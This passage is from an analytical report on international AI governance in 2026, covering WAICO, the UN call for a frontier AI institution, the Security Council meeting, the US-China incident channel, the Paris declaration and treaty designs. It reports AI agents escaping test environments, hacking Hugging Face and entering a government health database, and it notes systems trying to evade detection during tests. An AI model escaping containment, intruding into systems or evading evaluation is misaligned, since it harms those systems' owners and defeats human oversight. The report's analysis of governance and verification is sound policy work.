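The main argument for using the UN is that every member can help write the rules. Oweke compares AI with tax, where developing countries are pursuing a UN convention because they consider the OECD's arrangements unfair. By taking part now, these countries hope to avoid depending later on technology and rules they had no part in making. He also warns that without a central forum, countries will adopt incompatible rules and AI's cross-border harms will be harder to manage.

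American opposition is the largest obstacle to an AI treaty. The Panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. When the Assembly considered a resolution on military AI, the American delegation warned against the "unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A majority could open negotiations anyway, but it would face the same problem as the supporters of a forest treaty, because a treaty without the United States would not cover most of that computing power.

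Some officials think governments should work on technical standards instead. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, told the summit that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. His colleague Bilel Jamoussi called standards the most practical place to start. The ITU adopted a standard for testing large AI models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the work to put it into practice. Agreed tests would be useful under a treaty, since inspectors would need a way to judge what a model can do. But companies can ignore a voluntary standard, and the countries that write the tests have a large influence on what counts as safe.

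Supporters of a treaty could use the May 2027 consultations to propose something much smaller than limits on frontier models, such as a treaty on reporting serious AI incidents. The advisory body recommended such reporting, but governments dropped it. The treaty would require little of governments, like the one on nuclear accidents that they adopted within months of Chernobyl. If governments named incident reporting a priority area in May, its supporters could go into the review with a specific treaty to propose.

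## The World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and governments founded it by a separate treaty outside the UN, much as they had founded the IAEA seventy years earlier. Unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention, WAICO includes China, but the United States has stayed out. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications. China had ratified it by early December 2026, but no other country appeared to have.

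### From Li Qiang's proposal to a signing ceremony

China had already set out its general position in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: that each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI should be respected, and that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN so that poorer countries do not fall behind.

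In 2024 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI, and both passed unanimously. The American resolution, in March, dealt with human rights and safe, trustworthy AI. The Chinese resolution, in July, dealt with helping developing countries build their own AI capacity and had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). WAICO grew out of this concern with AI capacity in developing countries.

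Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). President Xi Jinping took up the idea at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November. By June 2026 the government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). But no other country formally announced that it would join until the day of the signing (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

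Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Governments that attended could sign the finished text or decline, whereas delegates to the IAEA's founding conference could still change the draft.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, less than four months later (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). On 9 November, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and would work to get the organisation running (Xinhua's report of his briefing (2026)). At least two more countries must ratify the agreement, and WAICO has yet to settle its leadership.

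### Votes, money and members

The fullest account of the agreement is by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. WAICO has only two organs: a Council of all member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session once a year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can also create subsidiary bodies.

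The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it has exhausted every effort and failed, two thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision, provided that at least two thirds of all members are there. The lowest winning vote at a meeting where everyone present votes therefore depends on the size of the organisation:

| Member states | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends |
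|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes out of 29 members and one vote out of three, but 13 is less than two thirds of 20 and one is less than two thirds of two. His worry is still reasonable, because WAICO could start work with three members, and two of them could take every decision. One vote would be enough if the other member abstained and the Council treated abstainers as not voting, as the General Assembly does. The Council could avoid most of this problem by postponing important decisions until more members have ratified.

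The voting rule would be one of the better parts of the agreement if the organization had more members. No member has a veto, so the Council could outvote China, and one reluctant government could not hold up a decision as Russia and the United States held up the talks on autonomous weapons.

Any state can apply to join. The agreement sets no criteria, and the Council approves each application. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, though it must still pay what it owes.

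Members pay annual dues on the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The scale has ten classes of contributor and a separate class for the least developed countries. The Council may also take a country's level of development into account. Other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals can donate if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services.

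Companies may thus help pay for WAICO, but they don't seem to have a formal place in it. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Neither SESEC nor Magliveras mentions such status for companies, NGOs or independent experts, though working groups could presumably consult them. Wilson and Baum's proposed body would involve NGOs and experts far more closely. The UN's Dialogue also gives outsiders a larger role, since NGOs can at least speak there.

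### A development body with a clause about risk

WAICO has four purposes under Article 2 of the agreement. Its members are to develop AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and fair environment, to close the gap in access to AI between countries, and to address AI's risks collectively while promoting safe and trustworthy systems. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and gives it these functions:

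- matching members that need AI with members that can supply it
- helping countries build up their AI capacity
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- supporting joint research and open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

Risk appears in one of the purposes but in none of the functions, and neither list includes drafting a treaty. Statements by the Chinese government suggest the same priorities. Guo said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* had reported similar plans in 2025 for training, research partnerships and sharing open-source models.

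The purpose on risk is probably broad enough to cover catastrophes such as a developer losing control of an AI system or a terrorist using one to make a pathogen. Since the Council can set up subsidiary bodies, two thirds of its members could create a working group on either danger and ask it to draft treaty text. They would not need permission from the General Assembly, just as IUCN did not need it for its wildlife treaty. But nobody has announced plans for such a group, and it could not deal with military AI.

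Magliveras raises the possibility of WAICO issuing legally binding principles or guidelines without a separate treaty. This seems unlikely under the present agreement. A mandate to "align and coordinate" rules only lets WAICO persuade its members. Members would have to accept that the Council can bind them, and none of the clauses he describes gives it that power.

WAICO could have its earliest effect through technical standards. A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid once enough governments buy only systems that meet it. If the Council adopted a good standard for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, companies selling to member governments would have a commercial reason to run the tests. The Council could equally well adopt standards that make Chinese products easier to connect but do nothing for safety.

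Two of WAICO's commitments could hinder control of catastrophic risk. One is its support for open-source AI, which helps countries that cannot afford to build their own models. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The IAEA had a similar conflict between spreading a technology and preventing its misuse, but it at least had inspectors. The other is national sovereignty, which SESEC lists among WAICO's principles. A government could cite it to keep inspectors out of its laboratories.

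### Who joined and who stayed out

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That made 37:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
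| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, though Guo did not name the newest. A Chinese science exchange centre estimates that the 37 in the table together have nearly half the world's land and people. China accounts for a large part of that.

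None of the 37 is a member of the EU, and the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia are also missing. Those absences were predictable. The absences among countries that often work with China are more interesting. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which all belong to the BRICS group of emerging economies, are not in the table, and neither are Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the signing (Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026)), so most of the countries there evidently chose to attend without joining.

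### China's case and the objections

China's main argument is that developing countries have too little say over AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi calling WAICO an answer to the call of the "Global South", a common name for developing countries. The UN's advisory body had already shown that the facts support this complaint. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips used for AI. A government in that position may reasonably care more about access to AI than about limits on frontier models it will never build.

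Six members of the RCC, a communications organisation of post-Soviet states, were among WAICO's founders. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) similarly calls WAICO a step towards balanced rules that also take account of countries still building their digital capacity.

China also argues that cooperation is urgent. A commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), argues that AI governance is fragmented and lags far behind the technology. Urgency is a less convincing reason for a separate organisation. Once governments had accepted the idea of the UN panel and Dialogue, they founded both in about the time WAICO took to go from proposal to signature. All 193 UN members had a say, and both bodies have since started work.

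The most common objection is that China will control WAICO. Magliveras describes it as a project "devised and so far executed by one state". SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether members will have a real say or end up adopting Chinese standards.

WAICO's voting rules give China no veto, and members are not obliged to follow its lead elsewhere. Zambia, one of the founders, abstained on the Russian AI resolution at the UN in November. China's influence would come mostly from what it can offer. It had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, while most of the other members have limited technical capabilities. A scheme for matching supply with demand would therefore mostly match Chinese suppliers with foreign customers. Those customers would depend on China for upgrades and repairs, and might hesitate to vote against it.

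Joining can still make sense for a country without its own AI industry. It will depend on some foreign supplier anyway, and a seat on the Council could give it a little more bargaining power than a bilateral contract would. Members could strengthen their position by hiring Secretariat staff from many countries and capping the share of the budget that comes from any one source.

Another objection is that WAICO will compete with bodies that include every country. Mills calls it a rival bloc that is attracting poorer countries faster than UN institutions can reach them, and warns that AI governance could split into competing camps. China replies that WAICO is meant to support the UN. The agreement refers to the UN Charter and to convergence with UN processes, and any state can join. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

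His support was real but limited. In the same speech he said that a handful of countries could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", which supports the UN's Dialogue at least as much as WAICO. The charge that WAICO splits AI governance is also a little unfair, since the OECD and the Council of Europe had written AI principles and a treaty without China well before WAICO existed. Magliveras cites a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. It probably will, just as European governments use the work of their own organizations. This would be harmful mainly if WAICO's members came to the UN with a fixed position and refused to negotiate.

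### Founding a body without the United States

China went ahead with willing states and so avoided the vetoes and compromises that slowed the forest talks. WAICO will also be harder to abolish than the UN's panel and Dialogue, because it rests on a treaty between its members and outsiders cannot close it.

Without the United States, WAICO cannot do much about frontier AI. Even if every member accepted strict limits on training new models, the limits would not cover the country that has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. China would have little reason to accept such limits while American companies carried on, and the other members do almost no training that the limits would restrict.

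The founding members were also self-selected. A government that joins for training, technology and investment may not want restrictions, and may see them as a way of keeping it poor. A technology body that starts with the most willing states could therefore end up with members that agree on sharing AI but have hardly discussed controlling it.

The United States took a similar risk when it began drafting the IAEA's statute without the Soviet Union, and it succeeded. But the Soviet Union joined those talks early enough to influence the text. American officials would now have to apply to a Council that includes China, Russia and Iran, and accept an agreement they had no part in writing. Developing countries have much the same complaint about the OECD's rules. A promise to reopen parts of the agreement might make an American application slightly more likely, but the Trump administration has been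 leaving international organisations, so it seems unlikely that any founding text would have persuaded it to join.

WAICO's members can still do useful work on AI risks without American consent. If they agreed on a system for reporting serious AI incidents, they could take it to the UN Dialogue in May 2027 as a proposal from 38 governments, about a fifth of the General Assembly. Earlier AI initiatives left most of these countries out. If the United States and China ever agreed on limits for frontier models, WAICO would also give China an existing forum in which to persuade the other members to adopt them.

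## The institution proposed for frontier AI in 2026

WAICO's members mainly want to spread AI. Two months after they founded it, another group of governments proposed a body to control its dangers. Norway and Finland began the effort. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign. They have since agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but the United States opposes anything that looks like global governance.

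### What the leaders asked for

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. In July, for example, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The UN's scientific panel described the incident in a September brief, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

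The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when "capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, that governments agree in advance to treat as a warning.

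The first version of the call had 22 signatures, including those of both Finland's president and its prime minister. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain, France, Japan, the United States and China were not signatories at the launch. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both this call and the WAICO agreement, so the two groups are not strictly rivals.

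The General Assembly could create a body by resolution to publish standards and invite states to meetings. Verification is harder, because giving inspectors a lasting right to enter data centres would require a treaty. The leaders may have written "enable verification" for this reason, since a body can help states check on one another without employing inspectors.

The leaders left most of the design open. They did not name a threshold, say who would vote, or propose a treaty, and the word "explore" commits nobody to anything. The pre-release testing they asked companies to do would not have prevented the July incident, because the agents escaped during testing.

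The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, wanted more than the week's appeals. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed them but thought the situation urgent enough to need practical solutions. His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to the leaders by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Governments could press companies for such limits without waiting for an institution, but they would still need a way to check what companies do in their laboratories.

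### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France argued that these risks were a matter for the Council because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

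Four outside speakers made proposals, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises:

- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also asked for fast incident reporting and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share threats.
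- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He added systems for verifying commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for incidents that affect global security.
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what an AI agent did during an incident.

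All four wanted governments to learn more about incidents, which is probably the easiest part of the leaders' call to carry out. The verification proposals go further. Amodei wanted states to be able to assess frontier models themselves, which would give an institution work to do between emergencies.

His ban on AI-made biological weapons might not need a treaty. In resolution 1540 of 2004, the Security Council required every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could pass a similar resolution on AI, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

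The American reply made a wider role for the UN seem unlikely. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation, China's ambassador responded with the opposite view. China's support for global cooperation fits with its work on WAICO, but it has required little of China so far, and nobody will ask China to open its own laboratories as long as the United States rejects global governance.

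### A line between Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", or SI.

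The channel resembles Cold War hotlines, but nobody has published the rules for using it. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify a call, or what each side would have to tell the other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before they face an emergency. That seems right, because an official who has never spoken to a counterpart may well mistake an honest warning for a trick.

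On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next session of the dialogue was due that month, but by early December there was apparently no public report that it had taken place.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as friendly despite new friction over American limits on chip sales. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

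Trump told the summit that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government would not let regulation stifle it. Reports differ on which kind of regulation he meant. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he opposed "robust" regulation, while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses a Turkish word meaning "globalist". Neither position is encouraging for a new institution, but only the second would leave room for strict national rules.

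The meeting also produced an agreement, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said it covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered major military operations. The narrower version would allow a great deal of autonomy on the battlefield, but even it covers military AI, which the UN panel, the Dialogue and WAICO all have to avoid. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

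The channel's advantages over an institution are that it needed no treaty and includes both leading AI powers. Its main fault is that it excludes everyone else. Australia would not have learned through a channel between Washington and Beijing that an American company's agent was in the country's health database.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and some of them signed a declaration on AI safety. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies:

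| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories. That list omitted Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but included the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both accounts agree that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

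The signatories committed to developing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also agreed that developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and will build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Under the agreement, governments and companies will share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will provide safe channels for whistleblowers.

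The shutdown commitment is the best of these because it covers the period before release, which the Council of Europe's AI treaty largely exempts and when the July incident happened. Other commitments are easier to avoid. For example, developers need to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that has never let outsiders examine its unreleased models could probably keep refusing.

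CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. The signatories did not agree on a level of risk at which a developer must stop, and the text sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. A defender could reply that a voluntary text brought in two of the leading developers at once, and that a public promise at least gives journalists and employees a commitment to hold them to. But companies usually find such promises easier to keep when they cost little, and stopping work on a promising model would be very expensive.

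The leaders' proposal for an institution was also narrower by the time of the Paris declaration. The declaration mentions the September call, but its signatories agreed only that it would be worth exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with incidents, and they left standards to national authorities. Three days later Norway, one of the two countries that had started the call, signed a non-binding statement on AI with Britain. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing, defence, safety testing and more compatible rules, but does not mention a new institution. Norway may still be working on the idea at the UN, but all its public steps since September have been towards cooperation between existing bodies.

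### Two designs from 2023 and later work on verification

Researchers had sketched institutions for AI well before the leaders did. Ho and colleagues, whose 2023 paper compares possible bodies with existing ones, described four models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement on the technology's opportunities and risks.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards and help countries apply them. It might also monitor whether they comply.
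- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would give poorer countries access to advanced AI.
- An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and provide them with computing power and advanced models for safety research.

Governments have since built parts of this early design. The UN's scientific panel does much of what Ho and colleagues wanted the commission to do, and WAICO has taken up some of the work they planned for the collaborative. The institution that leaders proposed in September would be closest to the governance organisation, which nobody has founded. The safety project does not exist either, though national testing institutes cooperate through a network that the Paris signatories want to use for evaluations.

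Ho and colleagues had good reason to separate the four jobs, because the IAEA's job of spreading a technology conflicts with its job of preventing misuse. The safety project needs to study the best models, but their owners may not want to hand them over.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out how a governance organisation might enforce its standards. Their scheme, also an early one, relies on trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. It would work like this:

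1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the state's system and certifies it if it is good enough.
4. Certified states refuse imports that were made with AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also stop exporting important inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

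The scheme borrows from civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The United States can bar flights from countries that fall short, so countries have a commercial reason to meet the standards even though the agency can't force them to.

This scheme is weak for frontier AI because the countries it would have to discipline are so large. If the United States stayed outside, the certified countries could in theory put pressure on it, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those countries also depend on American AI products and, in many cases, American military protection. Trade restrictions would probably work well against a small country that offered developers lax rules, but poorly against the two countries that matter most. Import rules would also be hard to apply, since AI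 may have helped to design almost any product.

Later research has concentrated on what an organisation could check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Some rely on security features in AI chips or on devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers in formal programmes. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. Much of the hardware isn't ready, so an institution founded soon would have to start with people and records.

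Scholefield, Martin and Barten's 2025 review of international AI agreements makes a stronger proposal. A developer using more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass audits of its model, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risk was unacceptable.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

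To compare these arrangements, suppose governments have agreed to treat a model as dangerous if it escapes from a sealed test network in at least 10% of attempts. An American developer tests a new model 200 times, and it escapes 26 times, or 13%.

That looks like a clear result, but 200 attempts leave a wide margin of error. The usual formula for a 95% range is

13% ± 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 200)

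which gives roughly 8% to 18%. The true rate could therefore be below the threshold. If the model escaped at the same rate in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 11% to 15%, and the result would be much harder to dispute. A low score would not settle the matter either, because, as Bengio told the Security Council, some systems have tried to evade detection.

Governments would need to decide in advance how sure they must be before calling a meeting or stopping a project. The standard for a meeting could reasonably be lower, since a false alarm would waste only some officials' time. Testers could repeat the experiment while the officials travel.

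| Arrangement | Who measures | Who is told | Who convenes states | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call | Independent evaluators | Not specified | The new institution | Not specified |
| US–China channel | Not specified | The other government | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris declaration | The developer, with outside evaluators where appropriate | Governments and companies, through arrangements still to be agreed | Nobody | Nothing by itself; national authorities set the standards |
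| Governance organisation (Ho and colleagues) | National authorities, perhaps with international monitoring | Not specified | Not specified | Depends on what states later agree |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | The developer's national regulator | The certifying body, through its audits | Not specified | Changes to national oversight, or loss of certification and trade |
| Network of safety institutes (Scholefield and colleagues) | Auditors overseen by the institutes | The network | Not specified | A pause in development |

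In December 2026, the developer in this example would measure the capability itself. If it had signed the Paris declaration, it would have promised to disclose the capability, but with no fixed deadline. The American government might call the Chinese government. No institution would have a duty to bring states together, but the Security Council could meet if nine of its fifteen members agreed, because the permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. France showed in September that a country holding the Council's presidency can get such a meeting.

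The institution proposed in the leaders' call would fill that gap by making the meeting automatic. This power would be modest, because states would arrive with a shared test result but would still have to decide what to do, and the United States could refuse to act. The meeting would still have some value because other governments would learn of the danger there, rather than from a press conference, and could protect their own networks.

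Under the certification scheme, the American regulator would first have to act on the result, for example by ordering the developer to keep the model offline. If the regulator did nothing, the certifying body could not order the developer to stop. It could only find that American oversight had failed and withdraw the country's certificate, after which other members would restrict trade. This might take months, and the model could escape or be stolen much sooner, so certification is better at preventing carelessness than at handling an emergency.

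Only the network of safety institutes could order a pause directly, and that power makes it the arrangement governments are least likely to accept.

### Secrecy, capture, speed and power

Governments and companies will want to keep test details secret. A score such as 13% reveals little, but anyone who wants to check it needs access to the model. Certification handles this fairly well because foreign auditors would examine the national regulator's work, so the developer's secrets could stay in its own country. The drawback is that other countries have to trust that regulator.

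Delangue's proposal to share full records of an agent's actions raises a more serious version of the same problem, because a complete record of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Evaluators could receive the records immediately, and the public could see them after the victims had repaired their systems.

Companies might also capture the institution. Three of the four outside speakers in Xinhua's account of the Security Council meeting ran AI companies, and companies signed the Paris declaration alongside heads of government. Large developers could favour standards that only they can afford to meet, or tests that their own models pass. The institution could let companies take part without a vote, as the chemicals forum did with industry. It could also collect a fee from developers and choose the evaluators itself, because developers that pick and pay their own evaluators will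 tend to find lenient ones.

Setting up the institution quickly enough is a harder problem. Even the IAEA took nearly four years to found. If the trend cited by the UN's scientific panel continued for that long, leading AI systems would be able to complete software tasks more than 100 times as long as those they can complete today. Any threshold written into the founding text would be out of date before the institution opened.

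The best way to keep the institution from being too slow is to let members update the thresholds by vote, as they do with the species lists under CITES. The General Assembly could also pass a resolution setting up a small office to receive incident reports while governments negotiated the rest. The US–China channel took only weeks to announce, though getting people to use a channel is harder. Even a fast institution would act too late if it waited until a model was dangerous, so governments should set the first threshold well below the level they fear.

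The most serious objection is that an institution strong enough to stop a dangerous project could also abuse that power. The countries that lead in AI could use safety rules to stop everyone else from catching up. Baker and colleagues warn that their verification methods need safeguards against this. Delangue thinks the greatest danger is the imbalance between the few who have powerful AI and everyone else, and he wants more open-source AI to spread control.

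Bengio also listed concentrated power among the three main threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but he argued that without international rules, a few companies and two governments would hold most of the power anyway, with no one else having a say in how they used it. This is a strong reply to anyone who opposes every kind of institution. Open-source release is a less convincing remedy for the most capable models because, as the Paris signatories acknowledged, users can remove the safeguards.

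This objection matters more or less depending on which powers states grant. An office that collects incident reports and calls meetings would be unlikely to dominate anyone. A body that could switch off data centres would need much stricter limits, including a vote by its members, a time limit on each order, and a court or panel where the affected country could appeal. Governments could start with the reporting office and decide later whether they trust it with more powers.

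## What a treaty on catastrophic technologies would say

The leaders who called for an institution for frontier AI in September 2026 did not propose treaty text. Lawyers and researchers have been working on such texts since at least 2013. Some texts cover every dangerous technology, and others cover only AI. They differ on what triggers the rules, what states must then do, who checks compliance, and what happens to a state that refuses.

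### Wilson's seven mechanisms

Wilson and Baum left the contents of their treaty to Wilson's 2013 law article. It covers bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, but not geoengineering. Wilson thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate catastrophic risk and that the other two would follow. He proposed seven mechanisms:

- Precaution: states would have to act before the science was settled. Once experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, restrictions could apply in every state until its developers rebutted the finding. If nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, states would still have to take modestly priced steps against the worst case.
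- A body of experts: scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives could set technical rules, require permits, ban a technology and punish violators.
- Courts: judges who understood the science would hear cases about catastrophic risks, either in national "science courts" or in an international court open to citizens. For some activities, the developer would have to show that the risk was acceptable.
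- Public participation: the experts would have to invite comments before major decisions that were not urgent, and take them into account.
- Rules for scientists: researchers would need safety training and would answer to professional bodies like American bar associations, whose members must report serious misconduct by colleagues.
- Laboratory security: dangerous laboratories would register internationally, announce certain work in advance and open their records to inspectors. DNA synthesisers would carry electronic locators and refuse to make dangerous sequences. States would also limit the number of such laboratories.
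- Oversight of publications: reviewers could make scientists remove dangerous details from a paper, but could not suppress it entirely.

The boldest part is a body of experts whose decisions governments could overturn only by a majority or two-thirds vote. In a treaty with 100 parties and a two-thirds rule, 34 governments could keep a ban imposed by the experts in force against the wishes of the other 66. A majority of the parties could also extend the treaty to a new technology and bind those that had voted against it. Wilson's model was the Montreal Protocol, but the power he cites there only lets parties tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already controls. Governments that told the UN's AI panel to be "non-prescriptive" would be unlikely to give experts this much authority.

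Most of the mechanisms are much better suited to pathogen laboratories than to AI companies. A regulator can license a DNA synthesiser and inspect a high-security laboratory against a known standard. For AI, Wilson suggested requiring an approved "failsafe mechanism" in any superintelligent system with control over weapons, but nobody yet knows how to build one that such a system could not get around.

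### A convention for risks not yet known

The Regulatory Institute drafted a more general treaty, the Convention on Existential Risks. It argued mainly that states should agree on a generic treaty in advance, because a new risk can appear at any time and negotiations take years. It also warned that a laboratory on a ship on the high seas could escape any effective state control. The institute could not lobby for the convention itself and invited others to do so.

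The institute's founder set out the main parts of such an agreement. Kohler (2020), in *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, defines an existential risk as one that threatens all human life on the planet. The risk is "urgent" if the cost of reducing it is rising rapidly or it is about to become unmanageable. His agreement would work like this:

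1. A panel of experts or government representatives decides by a qualified majority that a risk is urgent.
2. Each party must counter the risk on its own territory.
3. A party that cannot do so alone must ask the others for help.
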